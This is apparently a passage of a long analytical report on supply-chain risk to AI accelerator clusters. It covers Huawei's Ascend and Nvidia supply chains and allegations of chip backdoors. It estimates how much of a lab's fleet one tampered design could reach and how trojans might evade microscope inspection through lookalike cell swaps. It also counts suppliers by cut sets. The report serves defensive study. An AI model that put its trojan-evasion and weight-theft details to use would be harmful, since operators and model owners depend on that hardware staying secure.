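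Huawei designs the chips around the accelerator too. They include the Kunpeng CPU, the switches and even a BMC, so the cluster doesn't depend on Nvidia, Broadcom or ASPEED for these parts. Huawei needs many more network chips than Nvidia for the same computing capacity, because it makes up for weaker accelerators by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascends across 16 racks. Its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links far more:

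64 chips per rack × 16 racks per pod × 8 pods = 8,192 chips

Data travelling between distant chips in this system passes through several network layers, all using Huawei's own protocol, UnifiedBus. An attacker who altered Huawei's switch design could therefore reach much of the traffic.

The foundry for the network chips is disputed. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC has made Huawei's newest server CPU and the switches that link Ascends for shell companies, but their account doesn't include a teardown like the one that settled the question for the 910C. If they are right, an Ascend cluster with purely Chinese accelerators could still use TSMC chips to carry its data and load its models.

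### Old design software and foreign machines

Synopsys, Cadence and the firm that became Siemens EDA stopped supplying Huawei after the US restricted it in 2019. In 2023 Huawei said that it and Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nm and above. China also has its own EDA vendors, such as Empyrean, and the brief US restriction on EDA sales in 2025 gave other designers a reason to try them. But the Ascend 950 uses a more advanced process than 14 nm, and Huawei has not disclosed which tools it used to design the chip. It most likely used a mix of older Western and newer Chinese software.

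An old, disconnected copy of a Western tool receives no updates, which protects it from new malicious ones but also leaves it without security fixes. A copy from an unofficial source may also contain changes the vendor didn't make. Engineers who mix tools can check a Western synthesis tool's output with a Chinese equivalence checker, so an attacker would have to corrupt software from two countries.

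Dependence on foreign fab equipment is easier to document. SMIC prints N+3 chips with older lithography machines, exposing each layer several times. Patel and colleagues note that ASML could still sell China scanners good enough for 7 nm chips. They estimate that Huawei has spent over $9 billion on tools, both to equip its own fabs and to copy the tools. They also say Huawei created the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier.

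Huawei's future chips will need new kinds of foreign machines. From 2030, Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic in an Ascend chip, which requires bonders that join copper pads with extreme precision. Epoch AI lists Austria's EV Group and the Dutch firm Besi among the leading suppliers and finds that US controls do not cover their bonders. Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the final quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first six months of that year. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, introduced its own bonder in March 2026.

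US rules since 2022 have also stopped Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs, so fewer foreign engineers and remote connections probably reach SMIC's best production lines than reach TSMC's. SMIC must then maintain some machines itself or use unofficial parts, so it has to trust the machines' makers less and its own repair staff more.

### Cambricon and the cloud companies

Cambricon, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is one of Huawei's main domestic competitors. SMIC makes Cambricon's Siyuan 590 on N+2, the process before N+3. Epoch AI calculates from Cambricon's annual report that sales of this chip rose from about 25,000 in 2024 to 110,000 in 2025. The company reportedly aims to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including its new Siyuan 690.

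Buying from both Huawei and Cambricon gives an AI company two independent chip designs, but both designers depend on SMIC and compete for the same scarce HBM. Cambricon's 590 chip has 80 GB of HBM from a supplier that the company has not named. ByteDance probably bought about four-fifths of the 590s sold in 2024, so a change to the design would have affected ByteDance much more than any other buyer.

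Alibaba and Baidu also design accelerators. TSMC made an earlier Alibaba chip, but in August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese company was making the new one. Baidu has used Samsung's foundry, which is independent of TSMC and SMIC. As these companies move to Chinese production, more of them will depend on SMIC and CXMT.

### Nvidia's chips in China

Many Chinese clusters run accelerators, such as the H20, that Nvidia weakened to comply with US rules. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. Chinese companies prefer Nvidia partly because its software is more mature. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the companies could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

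The owner of an H20 cluster has to trust the same chip designer, foundry and memory makers as the owner of a Western cluster. The H20 owner also has to trust the Chinese server manufacturer and, for smuggled chips, a series of dealers.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risks of alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and provide documents. The regulator pointed to US proposals for tracking exported chips and said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It presented no technical evidence of a backdoor. The summons came only weeks after the US had agreed to let H20 sales resume, when Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

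Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that such features would help hackers. A company's denial is weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia would risk its whole business if investigators found a backdoor. The regulator's concern still had some basis, since Nvidia designs the chip, signs its firmware and supplies the reference values for attestation, and a buyer can't rule out a backdoor from the outside.

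The Chip Security Act, which US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. It would also require the government to study further security mechanisms. The White House's July 2025 AI plan also recommended exploring location verification.

One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

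200,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because the network may be congested. So the method can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but not that it is in China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that uses a similar method. Checking a chip's location doesn't require the ability to shut it down, but both functions would rely on keys and firmware that the chip's designer controls.

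The US has also tracked chips without Nvidia's help. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch buyers who diverted them to China. This is evidence that a government could access servers in transit, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a chip.

Legal chip sales to China have since stopped. In January 2026 the US began considering applications to export the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The chips went through the US so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This added a stop under American control for Chinese buyers. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products in the quarter that ended on 25 October.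 At Epoch AI's estimated price of $22,000 to $30,000 for a chip of this generation, that would be about 80,000 to 110,000 accelerators.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. The chips already in China will keep running for years, so the halt does little to reduce the exposure of Chinese companies that use them.

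### Fewer suppliers under one government

| Stage | Nvidia's current racks | Huawei's Ascend 950 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | Huawei |
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Probably CXMT and XMC, with some smuggled Korean stacks |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, SPIL, Amkor | Chinese firms that Huawei does not name |
| Network chips | Nvidia or Broadcom, mostly made at TSMC | Huawei, with the foundry in dispute |
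| BMC | ASPEED | Huawei |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Probably old Western tools and new Chinese ones |
| Fab equipment | Dutch, Japanese and American firms | Largely the same firms, with a growing Chinese share |

Replacing foreign suppliers reduces the number of companies a Chinese operator must trust, but by less than the official brand names suggest. Huawei's designs replace those of several foreign firms, but the foreign equipment makers remain, Chinese packaging firms take on work that memory makers do elsewhere, and smuggling brings in unvetted people. During the transition, an operator with old 910Cs, new 950s and some H20s must trust both supply chains, and is worse off by this measure than a company that uses only one.

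The concentration also makes some attacks easier. If a theft needs both an altered accelerator and an altered network chip, someone with enough access at Huawei could alter both. Huawei's engineers may also work inside a customer's data centre, as they did at DeepSeek, and that access could let them reach a model without any hardware trojan.

Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so Beijing could in principle demand help from Huawei, SMIC and CXMT together. How much this matters depends on who owns the cluster. It adds little risk for a Chinese AI company, because the same state could order the company to hand over its models. A buyer of Ascend chips in another country has no such reason to discount the risk. The Chinese company probably fears the US government more than Beijing, and Chinese suppliers protect it better from that threat.

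Western clusters involve suppliers under several governments, including those of the US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. That makes it harder for any one government to arrange an attack that needs several suppliers, and it gives more independent engineers a chance to notice a change. It doesn't make an attack that needs only one supplier any harder. The US government could put pressure on Nvidia alone, as the Chinese government could on Huawei.

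Both TSMC and SMIC have made dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, which gives investigators an unusual chance to compare the two in a laboratory for signs of tampering at one foundry. New Ascends will no longer allow this comparison once the stock of TSMC dies runs out.

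## How much of a fleet could one compromised supplier reach?

At the end of 2025, a change to the layout of a single chip, Amazon's Trainium2, could have ended up in roughly 46% of the computing capacity used by the AI company Anthropic. An attacker could probably exploit much less of that capacity, because the change would still have to activate, do something useful and, for theft, get data out of the building. Inspection could in principle expose a change that appears in every chip, but the best public tests used chips far smaller and older than an AI accelerator.

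### How a change spreads, and what stops it

A change to a chip's layout file appears in every chip of that version, whereas someone on a packaging line can affect only the packages that the line handles while they work there.

Revising a chip can remove a malicious change. Designers often fix errors after the first chips come back from the fab, and to save money they may replace only the wiring masks and keep the transistor masks. This would remove a malicious change to the wiring if the new masks came from a clean file, but a change to the transistor layers could survive several revisions.

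Busy fabs may use several copies of the same mask, so that several machines can print the same layer at once. Altering the data file affects all the copies, while altering one physical mask affects only the wafers printed with it. A new circuit usually needs matching changes on several layers, which makes the second approach much weaker. Suppose a fab has two copies of each mask, someone has altered one copy for each of three layers, and wafers go to either copy at random. The share of wafers with all three changes would be:

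(1 ÷ 2)<sup>3</sup> = 12.5%

Most of the others would have only part of the circuit, and many would probably fail their tests and attract attention. Using several fabs similarly limits an attacker, unless the attacker can change the data the fabs share.

A new generation of chips limits reach more reliably. By October 2025 Nvidia had sold about 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwells outside China, according to figures from Jensen Huang that Epoch AI cites. A change confined to Hopper would have been in 57% of those GPUs, but in a smaller share of their computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates a Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system as equal to 2.53 H100s, the H100 being the main Hopper GPU:

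4 ÷ (4 + 3 × 2.53) ≈ 35%

Chips within a generation can also differ. The B300, an upgrade to Blackwell's B200, has a different logic die, so altering the B200's masks would not affect the B300. Epoch AI estimates that B300s made up 37% of Blackwell sales up to October 2025. Altering circuit code that both versions use could still compromise both.

Google switches between TPU generations more abruptly. Production moved from the v5e to the v6e in late 2024 with little overlap, although Google has its larger training chips made in parallel. An attacker with access for a few months might therefore reach nearly all the TPUs of one type made in that time and none of their successors.

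### A worked example: Anthropic's fleet

Anthropic is a useful example because it runs its models on several kinds of accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.19 million H100s. Trainium2 accounted for about 52% of the power, and the rest went to Nvidia GPUs and TPUs.

Trainium2 does less computing per megawatt than the other chips. Epoch AI puts it at 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 977 for the Nvidia and TPU mix. For an average megawatt of Anthropic's fleet, that gives:

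Trainium2: 0.52 × 754 ≈ 392 H100-equivalents

Nvidia and TPU: 0.48 × 977 ≈ 469 H100-equivalents

Trainium2's share: 392 ÷ (392 + 469) ≈ 46%

At 871 watts per chip, this was about 820,000 Trainium2 chips. The 1.4-gigawatt figure comes from a memo by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but an error in the total would not change the percentages much. The 52% is less certain, because Epoch AI inferred it mainly from the size of a large Amazon campus in Indiana. Under Epoch AI's range of 35% to 70%, Trainium2's share of capacity would be between 29% and 64%.

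Epoch AI does not divide the remaining capacity between Nvidia and Google, so the next table assumes an equal split. It also uses the ratio of Hopper to Blackwell chips from Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. Every row depends on the equal split except the first row and the packaging example derived from it.

| What someone altered | What would contain the change | Share of Anthropic's capacity |
|---|---|---|
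| Trainium2's layout file | Every Trainium2 | 46% |
| Circuit code that all TPU generations use | Every TPU | 27% |
| Circuit code that Hopper and Blackwell both use | Every Nvidia GPU | 27% |
| Layout files for both Blackwell versions | Every Blackwell | 17% |
| Hopper's layout file | Every Hopper | 10% |
| Packages on a line that handled a tenth of the Trainium2s | A tenth of the Trainium2s | 5% |

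TSMC made the logic dies for all these accelerators, so an attacker there could in principle reach all of them. To reach nearly all of them, the attacker would have to alter several designs separately or find a library that the designs all use.

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre with Nvidia chips equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Adding only those chips to Anthropic's December 2025 fleet would cut Trainium2's share to about 36% and, on the equal-split assumption, raise Nvidia's from 27% to 42%. Nvidia would then replace Amazon as the designer with the greatest reach. AMD will become a fourth designer to trust, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

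As a fleet grows, compromised older chips also make up a smaller share of it. Epoch AI cites forecasts that Anthropic will have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. If all the Trainium2 chips from 2025 were still running, they would use about 13% of that power.

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that Anthropic built to choose which work runs on which chips. If one kind of accelerator failed, the company could use this software to move its most important work to other kinds. But a model that runs on four kinds of chip has its weights loaded onto all four, and a thief needs to compromise only one kind to steal them.

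### From presence to effect

How much of a fleet an attacker needs depends on the aim. For theft, one group of chips holding a complete copy of a model could be enough, provided the attacker can also get the weights out. Reaching half the fleet makes it more likely that some altered chips run the model the attacker wants, but it does not help get the data out. For sabotage, the damage grows roughly with the number of machines that stop.

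The trigger reduces these numbers further. If an altered chip waits for a particular input, the attacker has to get that input to the chip through software that the AI company wrote later and may change every week. A trigger based on time or use needs no such input, but it can't wait for a particular model or event.

Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, simulated sabotage that works without receiving a message or sending data out. The altered circuits give correct answers when new, so they pass the designer's tests, but some of their transistors wear out early. After four simulated years, the accuracy of transformers, the type of model behind modern chatbots, had fallen by 14% on average.

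A frontier AI company would probably suffer less than that. Its operators would have four years to notice rising errors on one type of chip, and by then the chips would do little of its work. OpenAI's computing capacity has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, everything a company owned four years earlier would make up less than 1% of its capacity:

1 ÷ 4<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.4%

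A company that grew slowly and kept its accelerators for longer would have more to fear.

### What microscopes can find

If every chip of a version contains the same change, an inspector can find it by comparing just one chip with a trustworthy layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well such a comparison works on four real chips, made on processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres.

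One team couldn't alter the finished chips, so it made ten small changes per chip to the design files. This created the same kind of mismatch between chip and design that a dishonest factory would cause. In each file, some changes represented an added logic cell and others a replaced cell. A second team had to find the changes without knowing where they were.

That team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope and lined the images up with the layout. It then used software to search for logic where there should be only filler, and for cells that didn't look like others with the same label.

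| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

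The software found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all replaced cells at 28 nm. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Puschner says the results justify "cautious optimism". His colleague Steffen Becker suggests that using a microscope designed for imaging chips in a clean room would raise the detection rate.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* used the same images to test whether poor image quality explained the misses. The researchers averaged about 50 examples of each type of cell to remove the noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright spots. With this method they found all the replaced cells in the original test, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed.

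But the first team had chosen its replacements at random, and an attacker could choose more carefully. The researchers found pairs of cells that do different jobs but have identical via patterns. There were five such pairs at 28 nm, one each at 40 nm and 90 nm, and none at 65 nm, where the closest pair was almost identical. In most pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. Better images of the same kind would not distinguish the cells in a pair, although more expensive methods that show how the silicon was treated might.

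To show that such swaps could matter, the researchers made a few in the layout of a small processor. The altered design let any program use functions reserved for the operating system, though they did not have it manufactured. Ordinary tests could reveal this version as soon as a program tried something it should not be allowed to do. A version that stayed hidden until triggered would need many more swaps.

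*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* argues that one person with access to the files could make such a change. The swapped cell comes from the foundry's own library and fits the same space, so the factory would process the altered file as usual. The argument about access is reasonable, but the paper did not test any foundry's controls. The researchers also had the whole processor design. A foundry employee with only an AI accelerator's layout would first have to work out which of its many millions of cells were worth changing.

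Designers can defend against this by telling their software to avoid the lookalike cells. At 28 nm, doing so increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

### Why 28 nm does not settle the case at 3 nm

Size is the most obvious difference. Big accelerators use dies close to the reticle limit of about 858 square millimetres. At the speed of the 28 nm test, photographing one would take:

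858 ÷ 0.962 × 36 hours ≈ 32,000 hours, or 3.7 years on one microscope

A 3 nm chip would also need sharper images. Halving the width of each pixel would quadruple the number of pixels and probably the imaging time, although a laboratory could use several microscopes or a faster type. It would produce more false alarms too. At the 28 nm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000, and someone would have to check each one.

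It is less clear whether lookalike cells are more common at 3 nm. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* predicts that they are, because cells have become more regular as they shrank. The evidence is thin, since the study covers only one library per process and the trend is uneven, with fewer very similar cells in the 40 nm library than in the 65 nm one. Transistors also changed shape between 28 nm and 3 nm, so the back of a newer chip shows different features, which might make cells easier or harder to tell apart.

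The published results are therefore good evidence that inspection can work on small, older chips and that a careful attacker could defeat one version of it. They do not include a detection rate for an AI accelerator.

### How many chips to inspect

Imaging destroys the chip, so operators can examine only a sample. The formula for X-raying packages applies here too. If a share f of the chips is altered, the chance that n randomly chosen chips include at least one of them is:

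1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

Real inspectors will miss some altered chips. If they recognise each one with probability r, and each attempt is independent, the formula becomes:

1 − (1 − rf)<sup>n</sup>

The table gives the number of chips needed for a 95% chance of detection:

| Share of chips altered | Always recognised | Recognised half the time | Recognised one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 | 29 |
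| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

Treating misses in different chips as independent is reasonable if, for example, dust hides the altered cell in one sample but not the next. It is wrong if the cell looks normal in every image, as with the lookalike pairs, because the inspector would then miss it in every chip. If there is a 50% chance that the method can recognise a particular change at all, examining more samples cannot raise the chance of detection above 50%. Changing the method, for example by adding electrical tests, would help more than examining more chips in the same way.

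The 28 nm test included too few replaced cells to estimate r. Finding three of six is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%, and the six replacements were random, not chosen by an attacker.

Cost also limits sampling. At about $35,000 for a Blackwell GPU, 299 samples would be worth over $10 million, not counting the cost of inspection. Even if all 299 were clean and the inspection were perfect, an operator with 100,000 GPUs could still have several hundred altered ones, which is too few to cripple the fleet but might be enough for an attacker to steal a model.

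Sampling therefore works best for detecting changes to the layout or masks, which appear in every chip of a version. The inspector needs at least one sample from each group of chips that might differ, so an operator with eight accelerator designs needs at least eight samples, and more if the designs have several revisions or come from several fabs. The operator should choose the samples from its own machines, because a dishonest supplier could send unaltered chips.

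### Has anyone found a trojan in an AI chip?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a commercial AI chip, although Ruhr University Bochum quotes Becker calling changes at the factory "conceivable". The allegations about Nvidia's H20 came without technical evidence, and the studies described above made their changes in design files or simulations.

Cases involving other chips are disputed too. In 2012 the researchers Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported an undocumented way into a chip sold for military use. Its manufacturer, Microsemi, said the function was an internal test facility. Investigators who find an unexpected feature may still be unable to prove malicious intent.

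The US Department of Defense first discussed hardware trojans publicly in 2005, according to Puschner and colleagues, and no case has been confirmed in an AI chip in the two decades since. This is some evidence against crude, widespread sabotage, which operators would probably have noticed when machines failed. It is much weaker evidence against dormant trojans, because few people are able to look for them. An AI company that buys GPUs does not normally receive the layout file it would need to check the chips against. The designer has that file, but no major accelerator designer is known to have published a full comparison of a finished chip with its layout.

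## How many independent points of trust stand behind a cluster?

An attacker who wants to steal a model from an Nvidia, TPU or Huawei cluster, or to shut the cluster down, may need to compromise only one company. The AI company that uses the cluster usually has to trust many more. By the count below, it must trust 1 to 11 firms not to enable theft and 3 to 16 not to enable sabotage, depending on the cluster and on how speculative an attack it wants to guard against. Counting people instead of firms would give thousands, and counting governments would give at most three for theft.

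### Counting with cut sets

Since the early 1960s, engineers have used diagrams called fault trees to work out how failures of individual parts can cause a whole system to fail. *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024) describes how they look for minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of part failures that are enough to do so. Attack trees apply the same idea to deliberate attacks.

Suppliers are hard to fit into an attack tree because analysts usually build one from known attacks and weaknesses, but a supplier can change the system itself by adding or removing functions. *Modeling and Assessment of IoT Supply Chain Security Risks* (2020) therefore recommends starting from the components and identifying their suppliers. *RIoTS* (Kieras, Farooq and Zhu, 2019) includes suppliers in the cut sets alongside the components.

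For an AI cluster, the method has six steps:

1. Fix the attacker's aim, such as theft or sabotage.
2. List the trust points that could contribute to it, all at one level, such as firms.
3. Mark which of them are enough alone and which need a partner.
4. Find the minimal cut sets by listing every group that could succeed and deleting any group that could spare a member.
5. Weight the groups by reach, and drop those that could not affect enough of the cluster.
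6. Merge trust points that a common owner, site, software system or government could compromise together, then repeat step 4.

In a hypothetical cluster, company A designs the accelerators, company B designs the NICs and three other companies make the memory. The accelerators encrypt data before it reaches the NICs, so an attacker needs one altered part to read the weights and another to send them out. Four pairs of companies could supply those parts: B with A, or B with any one of the memory makers. The defender therefore has to worry about all five companies, even though the attacker needs to compromise only two.

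Every pair includes B, so the theft fails if B stays honest, even if the other four companies are corrupt. Engineers call B a minimal path set, which is a group just large enough to keep the whole system working if all its members work. A defender with a limited budget should spend it on checking B.

Now suppose A buys B. The merged company could steal the weights on its own. It doesn't need the memory makers, so they come off the list of companies the defender must trust, which shrinks from five to one. But an attacker also has to compromise only one company instead of two. Intel already combines several roles. It designs and fabricates the chips behind SGX and TDX, its technologies for protecting data in use, and runs their attestation service, as Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* points out.

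Kieras and colleagues also turn cut sets into a probability. They multiply the probabilities within each cut set, then calculate the chance that at least one cut set succeeds. If each of the five original companies has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, each pair has a chance of 0.01%, and the four pairs together give:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.04%

(The formula slightly overstates the risk here, because all four pairs contain B.)

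Kieras and colleagues tried the method on a simplified self-driving car, using invented probabilities. When every part and supplier had a risk below 3%, the risk to the whole car was 5.5%. Raising the risk of one company that owned several suppliers to 25% increased the car's risk to 28.8%, but raising a different owner's risk to 25% left the car's risk at 5.5%. A supplier's position in the system can therefore matter far more than how trustworthy it is.

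### An Nvidia, a TPU and a Huawei cluster

The table applies the method to clusters built on Nvidia's Vera Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Huawei's Ascend 950, from the viewpoint of an outside company that buys or rents one. Theft means taking one complete copy of a model. Sabotage means stopping at least half the machines at about the same time.

The low figures include only fairly direct routes, and the high figures add speculative ones. They depend on these judgments:

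- **Designers:** Nvidia and Huawei are each enough alone, because they design both the accelerator and the chips that connect it to the network. So are Google and Broadcom, which lays out the TPU and supplies network parts for the same racks. The high figures add MediaTek, which reportedly worked on the TPU's data links.
- **Foundries:** TSMC is enough alone for the Nvidia and TPU clusters. For theft from a Huawei cluster, the low figure assumes that Huawei's own reported fabs make the network chips. The high figure assumes that either SMIC or TSMC makes enough of the other chips to act alone.
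- **Memory:** A memory maker can read weights but can't send them out. The high figures for theft assume that an altered stack could somehow pass them to an altered BMC, although the two have no direct connection. Huawei designs its own BMC and needs no partner, so its memory makers drop out.
- **Host CPUs:** Nvidia and Huawei design their own. For the TPU cluster, Arm, Intel or AMD designs the CPU or its cores.
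- **Power and clock chips:** The buyers don't disclose their suppliers. The high figures allow for all five leading companies, and the low figures for Nvidia and the TPU assume that Renesas, which sells both kinds of chip, supplies both. Huawei may design its own.
- **Design software:** The high figures allow for two vendors whose tools could add a circuit that later checks miss.

| Companies to trust | Nvidia, theft | Nvidia, sabotage | TPU, theft | TPU, sabotage | Huawei, theft | Huawei, sabotage |
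|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator designers | 1 | 1 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1 | 1 |
| Foundries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0–1 | 1–2 |
| Memory makers | 0–3 | 1–3 | 0–3 | 1–3 | 0 | 1–4 |
| Separate CPU designers | 0 | 0 | 0–1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate BMC designers | 0–1 | 1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Power and clock chip designers | 0 | 1–5 | 0 | 1–5 | 0 | 0–5 |
| Design software vendors | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
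| **Total to trust** | **2–8** | **5–13** | **3–11** | **6–16** | **1–4** | **3–14** |
| **Fewest an attacker needs** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

The bottom row is the most certain result, because it requires only that one company in each column be enough on its own. The totals are much less certain. Undisclosed suppliers of power and clock parts account for half the width of Nvidia's range for sabotage, so a buyer who could see the parts list would get a much narrower range.

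The count leaves out packaging firms, equipment makers and contract manufacturers. They could damage many chips, but they would struggle to add a useful circuit or make the machines fail together. Including just the main ones would add at least 11 companies to the Nvidia columns.

Huawei's low totals do not make its clusters safer, because they come from one company doing so much of the work.

Step 5 explains the range for memory. Suppose each accelerator uses one company's memory. When SK Hynix had 57% of the market, it alone could have stopped half of a typical cluster, and its two rivals together could not. With the more recent estimate of 47%, 37% and 15%, no company could do this alone, but any two could. As the market becomes more even, the number of companies an attacker needs rises from one to two, and the number a defender must trust rises from one to three.

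### People and governments

A count of firms treats each company as a single actor, which is reasonable if its management turns dishonest or an intruder controls its central systems. But a rogue employee can do only what their access allows. A count of sites splits TSMC into several points of trust, one for its central systems and one for each fab. A count of teams may include a design software vendor once or twice.

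A company can increase the number of employees an attacker needs by requiring two approvals for every change. Suppose 50 engineers can edit a layout, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of working for an attacker. The chance that at least one does is about 4.9%, while the chance that at least two do is about 0.12%, roughly 40 times lower. The gain depends on the second engineer examining the change.

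Moving production to a friendlier country does little to solve this problem. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, an expert says of American fabs, "There are spies, and there are ways to leverage people."

Governments sit at the other end of the scale. The eight firms in Nvidia's high count for theft have their headquarters in only three places:

| Headquarters | Firms |
|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, Micron, Synopsys, Cadence |
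| Taiwan | TSMC, ASPEED |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung |

If each government could compel its own firms, the United States could act through Nvidia alone and Taiwan through TSMC alone. South Korea has only memory makers, which need a partner, so it is not counted, and the total falls from eight firms to two governments. The same method gives two or three governments for the TPU cluster and one to three for Huawei's.

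Buying from more firms in the same country does not add independent points of trust. Taiwan's chip industry includes more than 300 companies and covers every stage from design to testing, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. A customer that spread its orders among dozens of them would still depend on Taiwan's government.

A government can also affect several designers openly, through regulation. The proposed US Chip Security Act would apply to any exported chip above certain performance thresholds, whoever designed it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists server check-ins and software authentication among the mechanisms exporters might have to include. If rival designers adopted the same component to comply, a flaw in it could expose all of them.

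### The two effects of adding suppliers

Suppose a theft could succeed through any one of 20 parties, and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is:

1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 18%

The 1% figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true probabilities, but the calculation shows how small risks add up when a defender needs every party to be honest.

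Now take two interchangeable suppliers with the same 1% risk:

Both compromised: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

At least one compromised: 1 − 0.99<sup>2</sup> = 1.99%

Suppose two suppliers each provide half the fleet, and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. An attacker who wants to stop every machine needs to compromise both, so adding the second supplier cuts that risk from 1% to 0.01%. But a thief who needs only one copy of a model can go through either supplier, so adding the second nearly doubles the risk of theft.

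These figures assume that the suppliers are independent. If both use the same foundry or design software, a compromise of one makes a compromise of the other more likely:

| Chance that the second is compromised if the first is | Both compromised | At least one compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

Even a modest link between the two suppliers removes most of the protection against a complete shutdown. When the chance in the first column is 10%, the risk that both are compromised is ten times what it would be if they were independent, but the risk that at least one is compromised hardly changes.

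Correlation makes the 20-party figure look better. If the 20 parties fell into five groups of four, and anything that compromised one member compromised its whole group, the chance of at least one compromise would drop from 18% to 4.9%. But each compromise would affect four parties. The average number of compromised parties is 0.2 in both cases, so correlation makes incidents rarer but larger. An AI company worried about theft might accept rarer, larger incidents, but one worried about losing its whole fleet should not.

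### The effective number of suppliers

Economists often summarise market shares as an effective number of suppliers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Three equal suppliers give exactly 3. For HBM in late 2025, when SK Hynix had 57% of revenue, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%, the result is:

1 ÷ (0.57<sup>2</sup> + 0.22<sup>2</sup> + 0.21<sup>2</sup>) = 1 ÷ 0.417 ≈ 2.4

So the market was about as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal suppliers. This figure is a fair measure of how much customers would be hurt if a supplier stopped delivering, because it gives the most weight to the largest.

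The effective number of suppliers is a poor measure of trust. If a fourth company took one percentage point from Micron, the effective number would rise only from 2.40 to 2.42. But the defender would have to trust another company, and that company's 1% of the memory could be enough for a thief with a suitable partner. The formula also doesn't account for common causes, such as TSMC making base dies for both SK Hynix and Micron.

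The sum of squares does have one use in security. It equals the chance that two randomly chosen units come from the same supplier, which was about 42% for HBM in late 2025. Investigators comparing two random accelerators would have had about a 58% chance of comparing memory from different companies.

### NIST's scale for collusion

Minimal cut sets treat an attack as either possible or impossible, but some possible attacks are much easier than others. Rekhi and colleagues grade attacks instead in their June 2025 white paper for NIST. Their method is to identify the attacker's intent, choose a threat that serves it, find the stages where the threat could work, judge how collusion changes its severity, and decide which stages to secure.

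For hardware trojans, the analysis starts with the case where all the relevant parties collude, then removes one party at a time. The integrator in the table combines the designer's own circuits with those bought from other firms.

| Who colludes | Severity |
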